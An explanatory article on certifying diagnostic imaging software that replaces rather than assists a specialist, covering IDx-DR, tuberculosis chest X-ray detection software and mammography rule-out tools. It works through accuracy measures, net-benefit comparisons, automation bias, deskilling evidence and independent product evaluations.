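# Certifying diagnostic AI that replaces an expert instead of assisting one

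## Software that reads images in place of an expert

Autonomous diagnostic software reads a medical image, such as a photograph of the retina or a chest X-ray, and returns a result that settles the patient's next step in care without anyone interpreting the image. Most imaging software on the market only assists a specialist, who still reads the image and signs the report. Software that replaces the specialist is harder to certify. Certification here means any official decision that lets a manufacturer sell a device, or an agency buy it, for a stated use. Two examples of autonomous software are a system used with a retinal camera and one used in an X-ray van.

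Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but about half of American patients with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official quoted in the trade magazine CLP in 2018. A system called IDx-DR tests for the condition in primary care offices. A staff member with no background in eye imaging takes two photographs of each eye, and the system sends them to a server for analysis. It either reports more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye care professional, or reports no such finding and recommends another test in 12 months (Lee, 2018). Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system in ten primary care offices (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*), and the FDA authorised it that year.

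A tuberculosis programme may send a van to take chest X-rays in places where nobody can read them. Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026) reports that some settings have as few as one radiologist per million people. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores each X-ray for signs of tuberculosis. People whose X-rays score above a threshold go on to a laboratory test, and the others do not. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises that programmes may use such software "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. WHO (2025) kept that advice as a conditional recommendation.

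### Assisting or replacing

Software that reads medical images is assistive if a person also interprets the image before the decision about the patient's care, and it is an autonomous reader if nobody does. Computer-aided detection tools for mammograms, on sale since the early 2000s, mark a region for the doctor to inspect, and later tools also rate how suspicious it looks. Neither kind replaces the doctor's reading of the image, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A recent example of assistive software is a2z Radiology AI's a2z-Drafter, which was certified in Europe in November 2026. It detects 182 kinds of finding on CT scans and supplies material for a draft report, but the physician reviews the whole scan independently and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

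Software is an autonomous reader if no expert examines the image, even if a person is involved elsewhere in the process. IDx-DR qualifies because the family doctor who sees its result and passes on the referral does not examine the photographs. Automatic analysis alone does not make software autonomous. Practically all radiology software analyses images without a radiologist's involvement, according to *Autonomous Radiology AI* by the consultancy Hardian Health, but a final report that no radiologist has checked is new. The same program can be autonomous or assistive, depending on whether a radiologist has to check its decisions. The British company behold.ai said that it had received clearance in 2020 to diagnose normal chest X-rays, but in 2022 UK regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the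 EU*.

Software replaces experts in three arrangements, which expose patients to different errors. In the primary care office and the van, software alone reads everyone's images and gives the result. An expert becomes involved only afterwards, for the people the software flags for further testing.

Breast screening allows a less drastic arrangement. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and software can replace one of them. The Berlin company Vara received a European certificate for this use in October 2025. The software replaces an expert, but it is not strictly an autonomous reader because a radiologist still interprets every image. The effect on patients depends on what the second radiologist used to catch and on how the programme settles disagreements between the remaining radiologist and the software.

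Rule-out reading lies between the two. The software clears only the examinations it scores as clearly normal, with no human reading them, and sends the rest to a person. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification for this use on chest X-rays in 2022, and Vara gained it for screening mammograms in September 2026. Oxipit advertised ChestLink as fully autonomous. Hardian Health preferred "partial autonomy", which is more accurate, since a radiologist reads every X-ray the software does not clear. No patient receives a diagnosis of disease from the software alone, so the new risk is limited to the examinations it clears. Unlike the van, rule-out reading is meant to save time for radiologists who could have read the images themselves. Oxipit claimed a 10–40% cut in their reporting workload.

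### Measuring a reader

Four measures describe how well a reader, human or software, distinguishes people with a disease from people without it. The retinal trial provides counts for the 819 participants who had both a software result and a full grading by independent experts.

| | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 | 581 |
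| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, is 87.4% (173 of 198). Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears, is 89.5% (556 of 621). The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that corrects for the trial's deliberate recruitment of extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. Both measures are calculated within the columns of the table, which group people by whether they have the disease, something a patient in the office does not know.

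Patients want to know how likely their result is to be correct, which the rows of the table show. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 173 of 238, or 72.7%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have it, here 556 of 581, or 95.7%. The US rule for retinal diagnostic software, in eCFR's *Title 21*, requires manufacturers to evaluate both predictive values as well as sensitivity and specificity.

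Predictive values depend on how common the disease is as well as on the reader. If *p* is the share of people with the disease, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

In the table, *p* is about 24%. Suppose a clinic uses the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 10,000 people of whom only 5% have the disease. Of the 500 with the disease, the software flags 437 and clears 63. Of the 9,500 without it, the software flags about 994 and clears about 8,506. Positive predictive value falls to 31%, so about seven in ten referrals are false alarms. Negative predictive value rises to 99.3%, even though the software still misses one diseased person in eight. A program that cleared everybody would reach a negative predictive value of 95% in the same clinic. A high negative predictive value alone is therefore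 weak evidence, particularly for rule-out reading, where most examinations are normal.

Tuberculosis programmes face this problem whenever they move software between settings. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, fewer than 5% of people have the disease when a programme screens a whole community, compared with 10–20% of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. WHO assessed the two uses separately because of this difference, and because community screening finds more early disease, which may look different on an X-ray. Sensitivity and specificity, which the calculation above held fixed, may therefore also change between settings.

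All four measures also depend on knowing who is really ill. The independent finding that investigators treat as the truth is called the reference standard. In the retinal trial, three experienced graders decided by majority, using wider, stereoscopic pictures that certified photographers took with a different camera. For tuberculosis, WHO relied on laboratory detection of the bacteria. A weaker standard can hide errors that it shares with the reader. In the retinal trial, a scan that measures the thickness of the retina showed swelling at the centre of vision in 19 participants, but the graders had identified it from photographs in only 6 of them. Oxipit reported 99% sensitivity for ChestLink and no clinically relevant errors in its pilots, but the 99% is hard to interpret because Hardian Health could not find out how the company had established which X-rays were normal.

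Most software of this kind produces a score, and somebody has to choose the operating point, the score above which an image counts as suspicious. Lowering it catches more disease but also sends more healthy people for tests. WHO notes that because the score is continuous, sensitivity and specificity can each fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. A figure for one therefore means little without the other. WHO compared the specificity of products with each set to 90% sensitivity.

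The number of tests a programme can manage can determine its choice of threshold. Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describes a screening project in Manila that began with a threshold of 25, chosen to match the 35% of people on-site radiologists had been referring. Referrals reached 37.5% within two weeks, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later it raised the threshold again, to 32, and referrals dropped from 32.6% to below 25%. The share of screened people with a positive laboratory test fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Some of that fall may be missed disease and some may reflect a change in who came, but it is impossible to separate the two from these figures because the score determined who was referred for the test.

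An image is gradable if it is good enough for the software to give a result; otherwise the software refuses to score it. In the retinal trial, the software gave a result for 819 of the 852 people with a complete reference grading (96.1%). Of the 33 others, 10 had more than mild retinopathy. The table leaves out these 10, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity from 87% to 83%. That would be fair if they went home without follow-up, but too harsh if the office referred them to an eye doctor, as the product's instructions require when a retest is not possible.

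A manufacturer's claims for a device apply within its intended use, the formal statement of who may use the device, on whom, where and for what. IDx-DR's statement covers adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and images from one model of camera. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, adds that the system does not screen for glaucoma or any other eye disease. The wording of the intended use determines what the manufacturer must prove and how it may market the device. A company whose program is certified for sorting a radiologist's queue may not market it as a replacement for the radiologist.

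### Who certifies

Three official decisions recur in this field:

- **FDA authorisation** permits a manufacturer to sell a device in the United States for its intended use, either after a review of a new type of device, as with IDx-DR, or after the FDA finds the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- **A CE mark** is the manufacturer's declaration that a device meets European law; for software of this kind it requires a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that audits the manufacturer and its evidence.
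- **WHO prequalification** is an assessment of quality, safety and performance that UN and other agencies use when they decide what to buy, as WHO's *What We Do* explains; WHO is not a regulator, and its listing does not itself permit sale in any country.

A buyer can't tell from any of these labels whether a product assists an expert or replaces one. ChestLink, Vara's rule-out software and a2z-Drafter are all in European risk class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk, although a physician reads every scan that a2z-Drafter processes. The distinction is found in the product's intended use. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, WHO's pilot assessment of tuberculosis software, which opened in 2026, accepts only products intended for use in place of human readers, an unusual entry condition.

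### Why replacement is harder to certify

A manufacturer can test assistive software by comparing radiologists' accuracy with and without it. The radiologist can dismiss a false mark or notice a lesion that the software missed. A tired radiologist may also follow a wrong suggestion, but the test includes that failure too. When software reads images autonomously, no radiologist corrects its errors before they affect the patient.

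Missing disease is a more serious error than flagging a healthy person. In ordinary use, the 65 healthy people whom IDx-DR flagged would have gone to an eye doctor, who would have found little or nothing. The 25 whom it wrongly cleared would have gone home with advice to return in a year. The software flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy, so its misses were mostly of milder disease. Even so, the FDA's summary lists missed disease as the principal risk. The agency accepted that risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and a repeat test may catch it, and partly because patients should be seeing an eye doctor every year anyway. But the yearly visit is a poor safeguard because about half of patients skip it, which was the argument for putting the camera in the office.

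Experts also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. In the retinal trial, the software cleared 6 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 13 with deposits or thinning of the kind seen in macular degeneration. The software worked as specified, but an ophthalmologist with the same photographs might have referred some of these people for further examination. WHO notes the same drawback in software that detects only tuberculosis and leaves other lung disease unreported.

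A physician who reads an image with assistive software is responsible for the result. For autonomous systems, American Medical Association policy requires the developer to assume liability instead, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022). The paper's lead author is a developer of such systems.

Experts also miss disease. The report of the retinal trial cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining the eye directly, found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease defined by the same grading scale. The software found 87% in the trial, but the comparison is loose because the earlier studies involved other patients and the trial's authors had ties to the manufacturer. Whether missing 25 of 198 cases is acceptable depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have examined those patients. In any given year,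 many Americans with diabetes have no eye exam.

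## Theory: how the value of a reader depends on the expert who is missing

Without the software, a patient might get no reading, a non-specialist's reading, a specialist's reading weeks late, or a specialist's reading on time. Whichever of these would have happened is the comparator, and the software is worth only what it adds to it. Sensitivity and specificity contain no information about the comparator, and on their own they cannot always show which of two tests is better. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a new test with 10% more specificity and 5% less sensitivity than the old one. The better choice for a clinic depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to treat someone unnecessarily.

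### Net benefit

Decision analysts put both kinds of error on one scale, called net benefit:

net benefit = cases found − *w* × false alarms

Here *w* is the harm of one false alarm as a share of the benefit of finding one case. If *w* is 0.1, ten false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one case. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces this idea to the nineteenth-century logician Charles Peirce, who set the "profit" of a correct positive decision against the "loss" of a mistaken one.

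One way to choose *w* is to ask how likely disease must be before a patient would want treatment. If that threshold probability is *t*, then *w* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* uses the example of a patient who would accept treatment at a 5% risk of disease. That patient regards untreated disease as 19 times worse than unnecessary treatment, so *w* is 1/19, or about 0.05. A *w* of 0.1 corresponds to a threshold of about 9%. The right figure depends on what happens to people after the software flags them. A false alarm does far more harm if it leads to months of drugs than if it leads to one more sputum test. In most applications nobody can measure *w*, so it is best to try several values and see whether the conclusion changes.

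The value of the software in a given place is its net benefit minus the net benefit of the comparator there.

### One device in two places

In this illustrative example, 1,000 of 10,000 people have the disease. The software has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, close to IDx-DR's trial results. Specialists reach 95% on both measures. The software reads everyone's images, but people see a specialist only if they attend an appointment. The harm of a false alarm is a tenth of the benefit of finding a case (*w* = 0.1).

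| Arrangement | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit | Software's value against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, everyone | 870 | 810 | 789 | – |
| Specialists, everyone attends | 950 | 450 | 905 | −116 |
| Specialists, 40% attend | 380 | 180 | 362 | +427 |
| No reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | +789 |

The software is worse than the specialists at reading images, yet it more than doubles the net benefit where only 40% of people attend. Where everyone attends, it reduces the net benefit. The two arrangements are equal when attendance is 789 ÷ 905, or about 87%. A single FDA authorisation can cover places with attendance above and below that level.

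The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If 80% of people turn up for the software's test, specialists need about 70% attendance to match it. If false alarms do no harm, specialists need 92%, and if a false alarm does half as much harm as finding a case does good, they need 64%. When everyone attends, specialists do better at any *w*, because they find more disease and raise fewer false alarms. At 40% attendance, the software does better unless a false alarm does more than three quarters as much harm as finding a case does good.

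Having a reader can still be worse than having none. If only 1% of the 10,000 people have the disease, the software finds 87 cases and raises 891 false alarms, for a net benefit of about −2. The software is as accurate as before, but these people would have been slightly better off with no reading. This matters most for screening whole communities, where disease is rare.

### Attendance in published models

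More detailed models of diabetic eye disease include the comparator. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* compares software with both no screening and ophthalmologists' reading of the photographs. Channa, Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, followed simulated American patients for five years. They assumed that 95% of patients would accept a software test in their usual clinic, but only 20% would accept an examination by an eye care provider. They set sensitivity at 87% for the software and 33% for the provider, and assumed that 75% of patients would follow up a positive software result, compared with 29% after a positive examination.

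Multiplying these figures shows that, of 1,000 people with the disease, one round of software testing gets about 620 to follow-up eye care, and one round of examinations about 19. The predicted effect on sight is much smaller. Out of 100,000 patients, 1,637 lose vision within five years with no screening, 1,625 with examinations and 1,535 with software. Most of the benefit is lost after diagnosis, because the model assumes that only about a quarter of patients keep to treatment. If all of them did, the figure with software would fall to 1,167. Persuading all patients to keep to treatment would prevent about four times as much vision loss as switching from examinations to software.

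The low sensitivity assumed for eye care providers favours the software in this comparison. When Channa and colleagues raised only attendance at examinations, to 80%, the software still did better, but the simulated providers were still missing two thirds of the disease. This result doesn't show how the software would compare with a programme that has both accurate specialists and high attendance.

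Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, used a simpler formula to defend a less sensitive product. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR and funded the study, had adapted its software to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye. Sensitivity was 81.5%, against 87.2% for the original system. The paper multiplies three numbers to estimate the share of all diseased people whom a system finds:

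population achieved sensitivity ≈ sensitivity × access × diagnosability

Access is the share of people who get the test, and diagnosability is the share of those tested who have gradable images. Diagnosability was almost the same for the two systems, so the handheld version finds more disease overall if it reaches at least 1.07 times as many people. That should be easy if small clinics can afford the cheaper camera but not the original.

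The formula leaves out false alarms, which were more common with the handheld version because its specificity was 82.2%, compared with 90.7%. Counting them at *w* = 0.1, with the paper's assumed prevalence of 20%, raises the break-even ratio to about 1.13. The argument still holds, but it depends on a forecast. Clinics had already bought thousands of the handheld cameras, but they bought them so that people could read the images remotely, and a clinic that owns the camera may not buy the software.

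The comparator can also affect the price. In their earlier paper on reimbursement, Abràmoff and colleagues derive a minimum price from what insurers already spend. If an insurer pays $100 for an examination and 40% of patients have one, it could test everyone for $40 each without spending more. The formula gives a minimum price of zero in a place where nobody gets an examination, although the software may add the most value there.

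### What the simple model leaves out

Finding a case is useful only if someone can confirm and treat it. *Artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems in low- and middle-income countries* gives the example of a tool that advises putting a breathing tube into a patient when no one present knows how to do it. In the worked example, the software flags 1,680 people. If the laboratory can test only 840 and takes them in no particular order, it finds 435 cases instead of 870. The programme could raise the operating point so that the laboratory tests only the people with the most suspicious images, but the software's sensitivity would then be lower than the figure in its certificate.

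The model also omits other diseases that experts notice. If specialists examining all 10,000 people would find 50 cases of other diseases equally worth treating, the break-even attendance drops from 87% to 83%. Channa and colleagues left other eye diseases out of their model. They argued that people with serious cataracts would see an eye doctor anyway, that few other cases were at stake, and that an American expert panel had found too little evidence to recommend screening for glaucoma or macular degeneration. The last point is fair, since an extra finding has value only if finding it early helps, but it is weaker for chest X-rays, where an expert looking for tuberculosis may see a tumour.

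Buying the software may also change the comparator. A ministry that buys it may train or hire fewer specialists, leaving patients ten years later without doctors they would otherwise have had. According to McCoy (2025), Microsoft and the Novartis Foundation have argued that AI might let poorer countries "leapfrog" richer ones. For richer countries, *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* warns that software may displace an established workforce that was doing its job well.

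As a rough illustration, suppose that in the worked example attendance at specialists would have risen from 40% by five percentage points a year, and that buying the software stops this growth permanently. Over the first ten years, the software produces a total gain equivalent to finding about 2,230 more cases. After that the place loses the equivalent of up to 116 cases a year, and the whole gain is gone after about two more decades. On these numbers a ministry should buy the software even if it can never go back. But the calculation counts only the specialists' work reading images. They also treat patients and teach their successors, so a country that has stopped training them will lack people to treat the disease that the software finds.

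### What a human check is worth

An obvious safeguard is to have a person check the software's results. How much this helps depends on how many of the software's misses the checker catches:

misses reaching the patient = (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − share of misses the checker catches)

In the worked example, the software misses 130 of 1,000 cases. A checker who caught 95% of those misses would leave 6 or 7 undetected, while one who caught 20% would leave 104. A specialist who finds 95% of disease when working alone will not necessarily catch 95% of the software's misses, because an image that is hard for the software may be hard for people too.

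In the study of the handheld retinal camera, the software missed 14 of 60 eyes with disease that threatened sight. Experts at the Wisconsin Reading Center, which grades retinal images for clinical trials, read the same photographs without seeing the software's answers. They missed all 14, and 9 others that the software had caught. The main reason was that the damage lay outside the area the camera photographs. Having experts check the images would not have caught any of the 14 eyes the software missed, and a camera with a wider view would have helped more. The numbers are small and apply to one camera, but they show why Abràmoff and colleagues could find their software less sensitive than its predecessor but more sensitive than the experts.

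A checker can also overrule the software when it is right. If the software has a sensitivity of 87%, a checker who catches 20% of its misses finds 26 more cases per 1,000 people with the disease. Dismissing 3% of the software's correct flags would lose about as many.

People also read differently once they have seen the software's answer. They tend to accept it even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The harm from wrong suggestions accounts for only part of each gap, because correct suggestions also helped readers.

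Other experiments have found that AI errors affect less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and 9.6 points among students.

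Reading an image correctly may not stop a doctor from acting on a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on simulated breast-imaging cases. When the trainees put a case in the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time.

These experiments probably don't measure how large the effect is in a clinic. The investigators planted far more errors than good software would make (in half the scans in the aneurysm study, for instance), and no patient's care depended on the answer. The aneurysm study also tested false alarms, whereas the check matters most when software wrongly clears someone. Still, the pattern is worrying for clinics without specialists, because the only person available to check the software there is likely to be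 inexperienced.

Assistive software can still benefit readers who are poor at catching its mistakes. In the radiography experiment, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, so participants gained on average as long as the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) warns of superficial human oversight, in which a person is nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already made. Having the checker read each image before seeing the software's result would avoid this, but it takes as much expert time as having no software.

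### Whether experts lose the skill

A check also requires people who can still read without help. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, where assistive software marks possible growths on the live video of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021 and from then on switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% on days when the software was off, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

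With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was more than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because doctors in the unassisted group may already have grown used to it and become worse at working without it.

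There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with the software, compared with 795 in the first. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and the doctors may have been more rushed in the second. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience also seem unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months. If the effect is real, they may have paid less attention because they had come to expect help.

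Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the question prospectively in Norway, with a co-author of the Polish study on the team. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The results therefore count against a loss as large as the Polish study's, where the figure for adenomas was 0.69, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

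Differences between the studies might explain the disagreement. The Norwegian team removed the software, while the Polish doctors kept alternating between days with it and days without it. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, which are probably the easiest to overlook. Early evidence on training is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures among doctors who had trained with the software, but the study followed only six doctors. Skill loss from assistive software is plausible but unproven, and the Polish team described their own study as hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters about it.

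In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who hand part of a task to software may put the attention they save to better use. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the software off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Neither measure can easily be applied to an autonomous reader, because it takes away the practice altogether, while doctors who use assistive software still look at every patient. The colonoscopy studies can't show how losing all practice affects an expert's skill.

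### Lower accuracy where there is no expert

If value depends on the comparator, a regulator could reasonably accept less accurate software in places without specialists. Supporters see this as common sense, and critics see it as a second-class standard for people who already have the worst care. The case for accepting it has four premises:

1. Regulators should judge a diagnostic tool by the difference it makes to the patients who receive it.
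2. In some places those patients would otherwise get no reading, or a poor one.
3. Software that is less accurate than a specialist still leaves them better off.
4. Insisting on a specialist's accuracy, or on an expert's check of every result, would keep the software from them.

Critics can reject the premise that a reader should be judged by the difference it makes, because patients have a claim to care of a certain quality, not just to an improvement. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that health care must meet a standard as well as be available, and that poor care may be worse than none. Supporters can answer that net benefit already includes the harm of poor care, as the example with 1% prevalence shows, so a device that does more harm than good fails their test too. They deny that a patient with no reader gains anything from a standard that nobody in the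 area can meet.

Without an autonomous reader, patients at a clinic with no radiologist might still get a reading, because the clinic may be able to reach a radiologist elsewhere. *Bridging the AI Gap in Clinical Imaging* (Soreta, Andom and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in Lesotho in which five remote clinics upload chest X-rays, software scores them, and a radiologist in the capital reviews each image and score. According to the programme's unpublished data, tuberculosis detection rose from 22% to 63% within a year. These figures can't separate the software's contribution from the radiologist's, but the programme shows that remote reading is sometimes an alternative to an autonomous reader. Supporters of autonomous readers can reply that a country with one radiologist per million people can't extend this to every clinic, and that remote clinics often lack a reliable connection.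 A regulator should at least ask whether remote reading is feasible before it accepts "no reading" as the comparator.

There is little evidence on whether less accurate software leaves patients better off. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI used with portable imaging and similar equipment outside specialist departments. None measured patients' health outcomes, and 14 had a high or very high risk of bias. Software may also perform worse on populations unlike those it was trained on, and those populations are often the ones without specialists. Supporters can point out that the human alternative is uncertain too, since WHO has remarked that readers in the field perform worse than those in studies. They can also cite randomised trials that measured gains in attendance.

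The final premise, that requiring an expert to check every result is in effect a ban where there are no experts, is the hardest to dispute. Defenders of human oversight can instead ask the state to test the software before use and audit it afterwards, but that gives up the check on each patient's result and makes the initial certification matter more.

Even critics who accept all the premises can object that a standard based on the comparator rewards neglect. In the worked example, software with a specificity fixed at 91% needs a sensitivity of about 90% to match specialists when 90% of people attend. If attendance falls to 40%, the software needs a sensitivity of only 44%. With no specialists at all, 8% is enough. A government could therefore make almost any product acceptable by letting its health service decline, and manufacturers could sell products there that they couldn't sell elsewhere.

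Supporters can argue that refusing the software would punish patients rather than the government that failed them. That is a good reason to allow some difference in standards, but not to accept software that is only as good as the care patients get now. A regulator could set a minimum accuracy that applies everywhere, and approve software below a specialist's level only for places where someone has measured current care. Such an approval would need an expiry date, because specialists may later attend often enough that the software is no longer an improvement.

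## Accuracy tests on stored images

Investigators usually test whether software meets a regulator's minimum accuracy by running it on stored images from patients whose disease status they know. Often they also ask doctors to read the same images without seeing the software's scores. These tests are quick, put no patient at risk and can compare a dozen products using images from the same people. WHO relied largely on such tests when it allowed CAD for tuberculosis "in place of human readers".

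### The evidence behind WHO's recommendation

The panel for WHO's 2021 guideline reviewed the three products that had a CE mark by January 2020: CAD4TB from the Netherlands, Lunit INSIGHT CXR from South Korea and qXR from India. The evidence came from three independent evaluations, and the panel saw the results without brand names. Analysts had set each product's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. The guideline gives the results as ranges.

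| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community screening | Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Community screening | People | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Patients at a clinic | Software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Patients at a clinic | People | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The software's sensitivity barely varies because the analysts fixed it. Its specificity varies enormously. At the low end of the range for community screening, the software would send 77% of healthy people for a laboratory test. WHO's targets for a screening test were then 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which neither software nor people reached in community screening. (WHO (2025) has since published new targets.)

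The panel concluded from the overlapping ranges that software and people differed little, but overlap is weak evidence of that. Even if the software's specificity had been ten points lower than the doctors' in every evaluation, the ranges could still have overlapped, because results varied between settings by much more than that. The analysts could not pool the results, and the panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

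The panel also argued that the evaluations might underrate the software. In many places, general practitioners or other staff with no training in radiology read the X-rays, and they may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations. The panel's judgement is plausible, but it gave no accuracy figures for such readers.

### Products against doctors

*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on this argument. Two tuberculosis doctors in Viet Nam, one with more than 30 years' experience and one with five, read 1,032 X-rays from mobile screening events in Ho Chi Minh City. The reference standard was Xpert, a rapid test for the bacteria's DNA in sputum. The senior doctor flagged more people than the junior doctor, so the team set each product's threshold to match each doctor's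 sensitivity in turn, then compared the product's specificity with that doctor's.

| Reader | Specificity at the senior doctor's sensitivity (95.5%) | Specificity at the junior doctor's sensitivity (82.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 42.2% | 57.1% |
| qXR 3 | 48.7% | 65.9% |
| CAD4TB 7 | 45.3% | 65.6% |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR 3.1 | 38.7% | 65.1% |

Six of the 12 products did about as well as the senior doctor, and none was clearly better. The three in the table were clearly better than the junior doctor. The weakest product in the study scored people with tuberculosis no higher, on average, than people without it.

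These figures give the panel's argument some support. CAD4TB's specificity was 3 points higher than the senior doctor's and 8.5 points higher than the junior doctor's. Lunit's was 3.5 points lower than the senior doctor's but 8 points higher than the junior doctor's. However, the test included only one junior doctor, who worked at a provincial lung hospital and was probably a better reader than a general practitioner. Both doctors were also at a disadvantage because they saw only the image. A doctor in a clinic can ask whether the patient has had tuberculosis before, which helps in judging whether a scar is old.

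The study had another weakness. The investigators ran three of the products themselves, but the other nine companies ran their own software on the images and sent back the scores. Codlin and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have had its own radiologists read the images and adjusted the scores, though they thought this unlikely. Afterwards they gave all 12 companies the clinical data, including the Xpert results, to use for training, so the archive can't provide a fair test of those companies' later versions.

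### Products against each other

Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, withheld the test images from developers and ran all the software themselves. They compared 12 products on X-rays from South Africa's 2017–2019 national survey, using 258 people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without. With each product set as close as possible to 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 67.7% for Lunit to 32.5% for RADIFY, which reached only 82.6% sensitivity. No product achieved 70% specificity, although Lunit and a newcomer, Nexus, fell short by less than the margin of error. Several products that WHO's panel had never reviewed did about as well as those it had reviewed.

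*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) reported worse results. It pooled five South African studies of community screening and tested the CAD4TB software on 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without. At 90% sensitivity, the software's specificity was 44.9%. Expert readers did no better. When any abnormality counted as a positive reading, their sensitivity was 85.6% and their specificity 49.8%, while the software's specificity at about the same sensitivity was 54.1%.

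The software did better on patients who were already ill enough to visit a clinic. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) covers adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam who had been coughing for at least two weeks. In a preliminary analysis, five products had specificities of 65% to 74% at 90% sensitivity. The final analysis includes 3,901 people and two more products, which widened the range to 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and Lunit also reached 70%.

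CAD4TB ranked first of seven products in that comparison but seventh of 12 in the South African survey, so a buyer can't rely on a ranking from another population. The rankings also include only products from companies that agreed to take part. JLK and RadiSen, two South Korean companies, withdrew from the Vietnamese comparison and declined to join the South African one.

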